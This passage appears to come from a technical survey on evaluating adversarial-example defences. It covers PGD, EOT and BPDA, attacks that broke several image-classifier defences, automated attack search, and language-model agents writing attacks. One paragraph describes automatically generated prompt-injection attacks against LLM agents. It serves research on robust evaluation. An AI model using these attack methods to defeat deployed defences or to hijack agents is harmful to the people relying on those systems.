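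They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down without steady progress, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. To see why, they moved an image slightly in a random direction and plotted the gap between the score of the true class and the next highest score. The plot covered changes of at most 0.1%, yet it was full of flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient at any point correctly describes the flat stretch around it but not the jumps, which account for most of the change in the loss.

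They guessed that the average slope over a wider area would be more useful. One can estimate it from the loss alone, by comparing its values on opposite sides of the image. For $M/2$ random changes $\delta_j$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard estimate is

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\left[L(x+\delta_j,y)-L(x-\delta_j,y)\right].$$

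If the loss is higher at $x+\delta_j$ than at $x-\delta_j$, the estimate shifts towards $\delta_j$. Over thousands of pairs, the jumps average out and the general trend remains. (The formula printed in the paper averages the network's gradients at the perturbed points, but the text describes finite differences like these. Averaging gradients would still miss the jumps.) Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random changes per step with $\sigma$ = 8/255 and took 100 steps, which required about two million network evaluations per image.

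The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. k-WTA had therefore removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training, probably because the jagged loss hindered the attack used in training, as it had hindered the designers' own tests, and the network trained on weak adversarial examples.

### The Odds are Odd

"The Odds are Odd" is the name of a detector based on the idea that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. The detector notes which class $c$ the model predicts for an image, adds noise to the image many times, and measures how far the other classes gain on $c$. Tramèr and colleagues rearranged the resulting score for each other class $i$ into two terms:

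$$D_i(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z_i(x+\delta)-z_c(x+\delta)\right]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z_c(x)-z_i(x)}_{s_2}.$$

The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead over class $i$ on the image without noise. The term $s_1$ is class $i$'s average lead over the predicted class after the noise is added, which is negative if the predicted class still leads on average. The detector rejects the image if $D_i$ is above a threshold for any class, and the thresholds are set so that it wrongly rejects only a fixed share of ordinary images.

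The designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. They had tested several attacks, including PGD combined with EOT, the averaging technique for randomised defences. The two terms explain why all of those attacks did badly. Here are some invented numbers:

| Image | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | −9 | 10 | 1 |
| PGD | −15 | 30 | 15 |
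| PGD with EOT | −32 | 40 | 8 |
| Attack that makes the smallest possible change | 5 | 1 | 6 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the model has already made a mistake, so it produces images on which the model is far too confident. EOT makes the mistake more robust to noise, but the model is still overconfident. An attack that minimizes the change to the image stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise often restores the original prediction.

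To get past the detector, an image needs an ordinary level of confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. A real image of the wrong class usually has both, so Tramèr and colleagues copied one. They picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class $t$ and used PGD to find a permitted change to the original image that minimises

$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

When this is small, the model's scores for the altered image are nearly the same as its scores for the real one. The attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the adversarial images with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. Using ten kinds did worse because the detector needs looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many ordinary images. Adding EOT to the same objective reduced detection to 0%, so the detector rejected ordinary images more often than adversarial ones.

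The designers had therefore already used the right method for a randomised defence, but applied it to the wrong objective. However, earlier research had found it hard to match another class's logits on adversarially trained models, and Tramèr and colleagues expect their attack would probably fail if the detector protected such a model. They leave that combination as an exercise for the reader.

### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

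This defence is also a detector, with two tests. The noise test rejects an image if adding a little random noise changes the model's predicted probabilities too much. The distance test attacks the incoming image and rejects it if changing the label takes too many steps. Ordinary images are easy to attack, which is the weakness in the title, so an image that resists attack is suspicious. An adversarial example just past the boundary between two classes should fail the noise test, and one far past it should fail the distance test.

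The designers' adaptive attack used a loss with four terms. One rewards fooling the classifier, and another rewards keeping the prediction stable under noise. The other two favour images that one more gradient step would push out of their new class, so that the images pass the distance test. Those two terms can't be differentiated, so the attack used BPDA, which replaces them with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could satisfy all four terms at once. They also suspected that the term for fooling the classifier was so large that the others had no effect.

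The designers' paper reported that at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with the margin loss, although the two usually differ by only a few points. The gap came from a separate problem in the designers' code. They had written their own version of PGD, which stepped along the raw gradient instead of taking the sign of each entry. The cross-entropy gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or smaller when a model is confident, and as large as 1 when it is unsure. Taking the sign moves every pixel value by a full step in both cases, whereas an attack that uses the raw gradient hardly changes an input the model classifies confidently. The gradient of the margin loss varies much less in size, so the attack that used it did better.

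The distance test ran the same code. It was meant to measure how far an image lies from the decision boundary, but its step count also depended on the size of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better if it had used the gradient's sign. The designers told them they had left the sign out on purpose.

Tramèr and colleagues dropped the four-term loss. They ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD, using the sign of the gradient, to get an adversarial example $x'$ on which the model was very confident. Then they searched the straight line between the original image and $x'$ for a point that passes both tests. Every point on this line is within the budget, because it changes the original no more than $x'$ does. At first they tried 1,000 evenly spaced points. This took several minutes per image, because the detector runs its own attack on every point. It also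 sometimes missed a suitable point that a finer search would have found.

A binary search was faster. It starts at the middle of the line and runs both tests.

- If the point passes the noise test but is too far from the boundary, the search moves towards the boundary.
- If the point is close enough to the boundary but fails the noise test, the search backs away from it.
- If the point fails both tests, the search starts again with a new $x'$.
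- If it passes both, the attack has succeeded.

Each move halves the remaining distance, so ten moves locate a point as precisely as about 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

### Can a program find the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool, "no matter how sophisticated", will ever evaluate defences comprehensively. No single strategy they used would have worked against all thirteen defences. They also note that other researchers had run AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time, on four of the same defences. It only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues had broken completely, and it could not be applied directly to many of the other defences, such as the detectors.

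One version of this claim is hard to dispute, because the "no-free-lunch theorem" of Tramèr and colleagues implies that any fixed program will fail to break some weak defence. But the same is true of any fixed list of techniques that a person might work through, so the theorem doesn't show that people have an advantage over programs. Whether a program can match an expert on published defences is an empirical question. The thirteen attacks give some reason to think it might, because they used only techniques that were already well known.

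*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the best way to attack most image defences as having a person write code, usually some form of gradient descent, and run it. The code finds adversarial examples far better than a person could, so this part of the work was automated from the start. Automating the rest means having a program choose or write the code.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program that searches through combinations of techniques experts had used by hand. The program can choose among eight basic attacks, including PGD, and their settings. It can use any of several losses, targeted or untargeted, including the logit matching that defeated The Odds are Odd. It can also alter its own copy of the defended model, either by deleting a layer whose input and output have the same size or by applying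 BPDA with one of three stand-ins. It uses the altered copy only to generate images, which it always checks against the real defence.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so the search runs in stages. It first runs one default attack with each possible alteration of the model and keeps the best alteration. Then it tries 64 attacks on 100 images, using a statistical model to choose which settings to try next. It keeps the best quarter, tests them on twice as many images, and repeats this until one attack remains. It then looks for a second attack that works on the images the first one failed to break, and then for a third.

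Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defended models and compared it with a version of AutoAttack that included BPDA. For ten of the models, the program found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. For the other fourteen, the results were about the same, and the attacks it found typically ran twice as fast. The largest gain came against a model with a detector, which kept 77.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 26.87% under a sequence of eight attacks that the program found. The designers of that defence had built their own adaptive attack, but their best combination of attacks had left the model with 31.6% accuracy.

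The program also came close to the handmade attacks on two of the defences described above. For an adversarially trained k-WTA model, Yao and colleagues removed the attack that had broken it from the program's options, to see whether the search would find another. It found one that left 2.31% accuracy, compared with 0.16% for the handmade attack. AutoAttack left 5.40%, so a standard tool had already removed most of the model's accuracy. For Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the program left 3.07%, compared with 0% for the handmade attack. It used a version of PGD that got past the detector because it was too weak to make the model overconfident.

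People still have to decide how long each attack may run, and this choice can greatly affect the result. The program discards any attack that exceeds a set limit, normally between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image. For another adversarially trained k-WTA model, tested at $\varepsilon$ = 4/255, accuracy was 63.56% under the normal limit, just below AutoAttack's 64.91%. With a limit of 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%, though the final attack took 38 hours to run. An evaluator who kept the normal limit would have had similar results from two automated tools, both more than 45 percentage points too high.

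The two tools also agreed to within 0.1 percentage points on five leading adversarially trained models. This agreement may mean more, because their designers had improved the training procedure without adding anything for an attack to work around. Every attack the search found against these models was a variation on APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the search can only combine techniques it has been given. In 2021 they did not think that inventing new techniques could be fully automated.

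### Giving the job to AI agents

An agent based on a language model can read a defence's code and write new code to attack it, so nobody needs to list the attack options in advance. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. The agent gets the defence's source code, a working version of the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and it must return altered versions of the images. The defence counts as broken if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

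To find defences to attack, Carlini and colleagues started with over 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most would not run even after a few hours of effort, usually because they depended on outdated software. The remaining 46 papers gave 51 "real-world" implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, which had been rewritten to be easy to read.

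Asking a language model directly for an attack never worked, even with eight attempts. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that follows the steps a person would take. It first gets the defended model running as a function from images to class probabilities. It then makes that function differentiable, tries a single FGSM step to check that the gradient is useful, and extends the step to PGD. In this early version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real-world defences. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

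Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems. None of the language models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Other failures came from not understanding the defence. In one case the agent handled a non-differentiable step by making up a gradient that added up the pixel values. When an attack failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never worked out how to fix it. The k-WTA attack depended on that kind of diagnosis, although the agents did break a k-WTA model, reducing its accuracy from 85% to 2% in the best run. They failed against Turning a Weakness into a Strength, where the best run only reduced accuracy from 49.1% to 36.4%.

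The version published in July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, includes stronger models. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the rewritten defences and 30% of the real-world ones, and the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well as Opus 4 on the rewritten defences, with 75%, but broke only 13% of the real-world ones. Results on tidy code therefore did not reliably predict results on the code that researchers release.

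The 37% probably understates what the agents could do, because some of the 51 defences are adversarially trained models that are fairly robust. For example, twenty steps of PGD left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with just over half its clean accuracy, so that attack would not count as breaking it. But halving a model's accuracy is much easier than finding its true robust accuracy, which is what an evaluator wants to know. Some of the defences also have published attacks, which may have been in the language models' training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since giving an agent the attack paper made little difference.

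More recent agents have done better at a related task. In *Claudini* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and other models tried to improve the algorithms that researchers use to attack language models. They started with more than 30 existing algorithms and a script that scored new ones, then wrote, tested and revised their own without human help. Their best algorithm succeeded in 100% of attacks on a language model that its developers had trained to resist them, compared with 82% for the best existing method. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods, as in the search by Yao and colleagues, and new ideas were rare. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one basic algorithm, it did far worse, even though it could search the internet.

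*Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. However, the algorithm that always succeeded came from work on unrelated models, without any study of the defence it later beat. The result therefore shows that agents can build better general-purpose attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they can find the particular flaw in an unfamiliar defence. People also supplied the library of methods and the measure of success.

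Two other results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a language-model agent will read. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates such attacks automatically, and succeeded against four of five defences that had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks. But *APEX* (2026), a study of a newer defence, tried AutoDojo with a different language model and found it little better than the original attacks. The study attributes this to that particular pairing of attack and model, and leaves the result out of its adaptive tests because the attack was barely stronger than the originals. The attack ran automatically, but a person still had to notice that it was too weak to test the defence properly.

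## Why does PGD count as an adaptive attack on adversarial training?

Plain adversarial training changes only the values of a network's weights. At test time, the defended model has the same layers and the same kind of output as an undefended one, so an attacker has no added component to bypass. This may explain why every attack that Yao and colleagues' program found against five such models was a variation on PGD.

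### The argument and its premises

The case for PGD runs as follows.

1. The defence consists of the network alone, with no detector, no extra preprocessing and no randomness at prediction time.
2. An attacker who has the weights can therefore compute the exact gradient of any smooth loss on the whole defence.
3. Following those gradients from a random start brings the loss close to the highest value that the budget allows.
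4. If the budget allows a wrong label at all, a loss that high usually comes with one.

If all of this holds, knowing about the defence gives an attacker no reason to invent a new kind of attack. There are no non-differentiable components for BPDA to replace and no randomness for EOT to average over, so the attacker only has to do the optimisation well. PGD also tests the designers' claim directly, because it searches for the highest loss within the budget, which is what adversarial training tries to lower.

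The weakest of these premises is that gradients lead close to the maximum. It has to be tested for each trained model, and if it is false, the only sign may be a robustness score that is too high. The others are easier to check. Anyone can read the code to see whether the defence is only a network. The choice of loss matters somewhat, because cross-entropy and the margin loss can rank changes to an input differently, but an evaluator can try both.

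PGD counts as an adaptive attack only when the evaluator has confirmed that the defense contains nothing the attack must work around, and has chosen the loss, step size and number of steps so that the search converges on the particular model being tested. A run of ten steps at default settings is still only a standard white-box attack.

Some defences that use adversarial training need PGD with a new loss. Asymmetrical adversarial training, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, uses one adversarially trained detector per class. In one version, a standard classifier picks a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only the detector for the predicted class matters. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a loss that targets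 one wrong class at a time and ran 100 steps of PGD for each. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Using 200 steps and ten restarts lowered it by only about one more point, so ordinary PGD was enough once the loss matched the way the defence combines its networks.

### PGD from 100,000 starting points

The best-known evidence that PGD gets close to the maximum comes from Mądry and colleagues. They tested five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10 on both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. In every case the final losses fell in a narrow range, with none far above the rest. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

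The PGD runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss surface therefore seems to have many separate peaks of about the same height, which helps an attacker because finding any one of them is enough.

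From this, Mądry and colleagues suggest that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack relies only on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They conjecture that no such attack will find a much higher loss than PGD, so a model that resists PGD should resist the others too. Their CIFAR-10 results fit the conjecture. The network kept 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of ordinary PGD, and 46.8% against 30 steps with a different loss, taken from earlier work by Carlini and Wagner.

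*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* calls PGD a "universal" first-order adversary but does not prove that PGD finds the highest loss. The paper acknowledges that isolated peaks with much higher loss may exist, but argues that any gradient method would struggle to find them. It compares this to cryptography, which usually promises security only against attackers with limited computing time.

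If PGD reached some higher peak from more than about 0.003% of starting points, the 100,000 runs would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it. They could easily have missed a peak that PGD reaches from a smaller share of starting points, and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image leave plenty of room for one. The sample of ten images is also small.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that PGD could produce closely clustered losses while consistently missing higher ones. Against the rounding defence, where PGD never leaves its starting point, 100,000 runs would all give similar, low losses, even though much higher ones exist nearby. On a normally trained network this hardly matters, because PGD finds high losses and the attack succeeds. On an adversarially trained network the losses are low, and we can't tell from the experiment whether training removed the high ones or made them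 hard to reach. To decide that, we need to know how training changes the loss surface.

### Danskin's theorem and approximate maxima

Adversarial training lowers the loss on one changed version of each image at a time. It isn't obvious that this lowers the loss under the worst change, because the worst change may be a different one after the weights move. Danskin's theorem addresses this. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss with weights $\theta$ when the attacker makes the change $\delta$, and $\phi(\theta)$ for the highest loss over all permitted changes. If $g$ is smooth in the weights and a single change $\delta^*$ gives the maximum, then

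$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The trainer can get the gradient of the worst-case loss by holding the worst change to the input fixed and computing the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights.

If several changes tie for worst, $\phi$ may have no gradient. The theorem then gives only the rate at which it changes when the weights move in a direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*}\ h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

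where $\Delta^*$ is the set of tied changes. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary from this, that stepping against the gradient at any one of the tied changes lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. They show that such a step can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

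Suppose a model has two weights, and two changes to an image tie for the highest loss. The loss has gradient (1, 2) in the weights for one change and (1, −2) for the other. A small step of size $s$ against the first gradient moves the weights by $(-s,-2s)$. The loss under the first change falls by $5s$, but the loss under the second rises by $3s$, so the worst-case loss goes up. Moving the weights by $(-s,0)$ would have lowered both. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) summarises the point that the best direction depends on all the solutions to the attacker's problem. Exact ties may be rare, but the 100,000-start experiment found many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so near-ties are probably common.

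Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected method called Danskin's Descent Direction. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with it gained robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training gives better results on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales its inputs. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker finds a true maximum, but PGD finds a local one, and training usually stops it early. Mądry and colleagues answer that one can shrink the allowed region until PGD's result is the highest point in it, then apply the theorem to that smaller region. At best, training then makes progress against an attacker who stays in the smaller region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that weight updates can be misleading if the changes used to compute them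 are far from the worst ones.

These gaps affect the case for adversarial training as a defence more than the case for PGD as a test. Once training has ended, an attack's success depends on the loss surface that the weights produce, whether or not a theorem justified the updates. If the updates were poor, the model should be less robust, and a good attack will reveal this. The danger for an evaluator is a training attack so weak that the model can defeat it while still having adversarial examples.

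### How adversarial training changes the loss surface

There is an informal reason to expect that training against a strong attack makes the loss smooth. Cross-entropy loss is never negative, so if training actually lowers the highest loss within the budget to, say, 1, the loss lies between 0 and 1 throughout the allowed region and cannot have tall spikes there.

A model can learn to defeat a weak attack without becoming robust. FGSM tries only one changed version of each image, so training can defeat it by turning the gradient towards a harmless change. An attack that recomputes the gradient after every step, as PGD does, is harder to defeat this way.

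Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured this effect. If the loss $\ell$ were a straight-line function of the image, its gradient at $x$ would predict its value everywhere. They define the local linearity measure as the largest error in that prediction within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\,\right|.$$

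A small $\gamma$ means the loss surface is nearly linear. Networks of the same kind were trained on CIFAR-10 using attacks with different numbers of steps, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each network was then tested with a strong attack that targets every wrong class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | Rough size of $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
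| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

The change between two steps and four is abrupt. A model that guesses at random among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the gradient's prediction useless, while an error of 0.1 leaves it quite accurate.

The definition also implies a limit on how far a single step can fall short. Let $G$ be the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the gradient predicts that FGSM will reach a loss of $\ell(x)+\varepsilon G$ and that no permitted change will do better. Each prediction can be wrong by at most $\gamma$, so

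$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;-\;\ell(x_{\text{FGSM}})\;\le\;2\gamma.$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.1, one step from the original image gets within 0.2 of the highest possible loss. A gap of 0.2 can still change the predicted label. If the true class has a probability of 50%, raising the loss by 0.2 reduces that probability to about 41%, which may put another class ahead. FGSM is therefore not a sufficient test even on a nearly linear loss surface, but on such a surface further steps start close to the maximum loss and have an informative gradient to follow.

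This evidence is partly circular, because Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD to search for the largest error, and that search could have missed a spike. It did find large errors in the networks trained with one or two steps, so it can detect at least some jagged surfaces. The researchers measured the error on training images, where the surface may be smoother than on new ones.

A second measurement avoids gradient search. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared a normally trained vision transformer with one trained on three-step PGD, using 10,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. For each image, they picked two random changes within the budget and a point on the line between them, then compared the loss at that point with a straight-line estimate from the two ends. The average squared error was 0.00355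 for the normal model and 0.0000082 for the adversarially trained one, about 430 times smaller. Curvature relative to the size of the gradient was around 10,000 for the normal model and about 2 for the adversarially trained one. Both quantities vary so much between images that the averages are only rough guides, and random changes can miss a narrow spike in the loss. They also found that the gradient grows considerably on the way from an image to its adversarial version, which is a good reason to measure it again at each step.

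Together these results provide much of the evidence that the 100,000 starts could not. A loss surface this smooth is very unlike that of the rounding defence or k-WTA, so if PGD finds only low losses on such networks, their worst-case losses are probably low too. The same evidence shows that this conclusion depends on how the model was trained, and that it would be badly wrong for a model trained with a one-step or two-step attack.

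### Is it safe to test with the attack used in training?

If PGD produced the training examples, a good score against PGD may show only that the model has learned to handle PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn against reusing the training attack for evaluation, even if it was the strongest known for the threat model, because the model has been tuned against it and it is probably no longer the strongest. Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras helped write both this warning and the 2017 paper on PGD training.

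Testing an FGSM-trained network only against FGSM can greatly overstate its robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, and it classified those examples more accurately than clean images (95.1% versus 90.3%). Seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. They attribute this to FGSM producing a very restricted set of examples, which a network can learn to recognise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar drop on ImageNet, where a transformer partway through FGSM training had 52% accuracy against FGSM but 9.78% against 100 steps of PGD.

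PGD counts as an adaptive attack on adversarial training partly because the PGD used in evaluation is usually very different from the PGD used in training. Training has to attack every image again on each pass through the data, so each attack must use little computation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that three-step PGD training took nearly four times as much computation as normal training. Trainers therefore often use about ten steps from one random start. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarts during training, since each image gets a new starting point the next time it comes up. An evaluator attacks each test image only once, so can use far more computation on it. An evaluator who runs 100 steps from each of 20 starting points computes 2,000 gradients per image, compared with seven each time an image came up in the CIFAR-10 training.

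| Model | Training attack | Accuracy under training attack | Accuracy under longer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | FGSM | 95.1% | 0.0% (20 steps) |
| ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | FGSM | 52% | 9.78% (100 steps) |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) |

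Reusing the training attack overestimated accuracy under attack in all four cases, as Carlini and colleagues would predict. For the two models trained with PGD, the overestimate was about four percentage points, and running PGD for longer was enough to reveal it. The results of Qin and colleagues also suggest that models do not mainly learn to exploit the shortness of the training attack. Increasing that attack from 4 steps to 16 changed accuracy under their strong attack by only 0.23 points.

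A longer run doesn't fully address the warning, because it uses the same loss and gradients as the short one. If training has made those gradients misleading in a way that extra steps can't overcome, both attacks will fail. This can happen unintentionally, as when the first layer of the MNIST network learned to output zero for pixel values below certain thresholds, which left pixels in that range with no gradient. Carlini and colleagues also caution that there is little value in running several nearly identical attacks, such as PGD and an older method that differs mainly in lacking a random start.

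Changing the loss is a better check. Qin and colleagues attacked one of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks first with a margin loss on the highest-scoring wrong class, then with a stronger attack that targeted each wrong class separately. Accuracy fell from 54.43% to 48.79%. Another network, which they had trained to have a nearly linear loss surface, lost only about two points under the same increase in attack strength. Qin and colleagues suggest that standard adversarial training may still hide some gradients.

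An evaluation that uses only one loss and one kind of run can overestimate robustness by more than five points. However, the attack that exposed the error still followed the network's gradients within the budget. It needed a better objective and more runs, but it did not have to bypass the defence.

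## What do more iterations, restarts and momentum add?

Besides the loss, an evaluator running PGD chooses the number of steps, the step size, the number of starting points, and whether to add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Each step needs one gradient computation, so running $N$ steps from each of $R$ starting points takes up to $N \times R$ gradient computations per image. The attack usually needs far fewer on images where it succeeds, because it can stop at the first misclassification.

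In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran up to 1,000 steps of PGD per image on twelve models trained to be robust. One CIFAR-10 model kept 62.0% accuracy. PGD took fewer than five steps on average to break the images that it broke, so about 99.8% of the 6.2 million gradients were computed on images that it never broke. Better settings can only help with images that have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget but that an ordinary run misses. There are usually few of these, and finding them takes a lot of computation.

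### Step size and number of steps

A run can fail because it has too few steps. With step size $\alpha$, a pixel value needs up to $2\varepsilon/\alpha$ steps to cross its allowed range, which is eight steps when $\alpha = \varepsilon/4$ and 200 when $\alpha = \varepsilon/100$.

Large steps can also keep PGD from reaching a peak in the loss, because it moves a pixel value by the full $\alpha$ even when the gradient is tiny. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel value is 105, the value is now 104, and the step size is 2. The value then alternates between 106 and 104 and never reaches 105. With $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$, each step moves a pixel value from anywhere in its allowed range to one end of it, so the attack never tries the values in between.

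Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured how much the step size matters in PGD, using the cross-entropy loss and 100 steps from each of five starting points. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models that they tested at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$ and $\varepsilon/4$ gave accuracies within 0.16 percentage points of each other. A step size of $2\varepsilon$ left accuracy 0.7 to 1.6 points higher. But the largest step lowered accuracy the most on some defences that seem to mask their gradients, and one of these kept 66.8% accuracy at $\varepsilon/4$ and 57.3% at $2\varepsilon$. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with steps this large works more like a random search, which suits a model whose gradients are misleading.

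Once the step size is reasonable, extra steps soon add little. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released for public testing. Its accuracy was 47.04% under a 20-step attack and 45.29% under a 100-step attack. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on downsampled ImageNet images and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under a 20-step attack and 57.2% under a 100-step attack.

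In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) ran up to 1,000 attack steps on a network whose training reuses adversarial examples from earlier passes through the data. Accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. Using 25 times as much computation therefore lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points.

### Why a fixed step can stall

Plain PGD computes each new image from only the current image and the gradient there, so a run that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same steps forever.

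Doldo and colleagues found that projected gradient descent often gets stuck in a cycle on images it can't break. In their two-dimensional example, the allowed region is a square and the nearest adversarial example lies just outside one side. The gradient points towards it, so each step pushes the image over that side and the projection brings it back. Each step also moves the image along the side, past the point closest to the adversarial example, and the next step moves it back past that point, so the image ends up alternating between two positions. Doldo and colleagues also saw longer cycles, especially on small images such as those in CIFAR-10, but they saw no cycles in the interior of the allowed region.

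The cycle can start late. In two runs on the CIFAR-10 model that kept 62.0% accuracy, a cycle of length two began after 845 steps and one of length four after 934. On eight of the twelve models, however, at least half of the unbroken images were cycling within 90 steps, so more than 900 of their 1,000 steps only revisited points the attack had already tried.

Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint of each image the attack visits and stop the attack as soon as one repeats. This doesn't change the measured accuracy, because the remaining steps would only revisit the same images. Stopping early avoided between 42% and 96% of the gradient computations on ten models, but less than 2% on the other two, where most runs never started to cycle.

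Another remedy is to vary the step size. Chiang and colleagues draw a separate random step for every pixel value, between zero and twice the usual size. On Mądry and colleagues' network, this lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% with 100. Random steps seem to speed up the attack there, and a longer ordinary run catches up. On a robust network for handwritten digits, however, the random version was still 0.91 points ahead after 500 steps.

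Most later attacks shrink the step size during the run, so that early steps explore and later ones converge on a local maximum of the loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) describes several such schedules. One cuts the step size tenfold at two points during the run, and another lowers it smoothly from $2\varepsilon$ to zero.

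### Restarts

A run that converges can still end on a peak too low to change the label, and more steps won't move it to a different one. A restart gives the attack another chance from a new random point. If one run breaks a particular image with probability $p$, and the starting points are independent, then $R$ runs break it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^R.$$

Each image has its own $p$. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 images. The attack always breaks 450 of them and never breaks 520, and on the other 30 each run succeeds with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they show how the average result would change:

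| Runs | Chance that a hard image survives | Hard images left | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 28.5 | 54.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 18.0 | 53.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.2 | 52.0% |

The first run breaks about 450 images, and the next 99 runs together break about 28 more. A single run therefore overestimates robust accuracy by almost three percentage points here, even if it has fully converged.

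A score that has stopped falling doesn't prove that the remaining images are robust. If each run had only a $p = 0.0001$ chance of breaking each of 30 of the 520 remaining images, a hundred runs would break 0.3 of them on average, and the evaluator would probably see no change in the score.

Restarts usually have a small effect on adversarially trained models. Mahdi and colleagues repeated their 40-step attack from several starting points:

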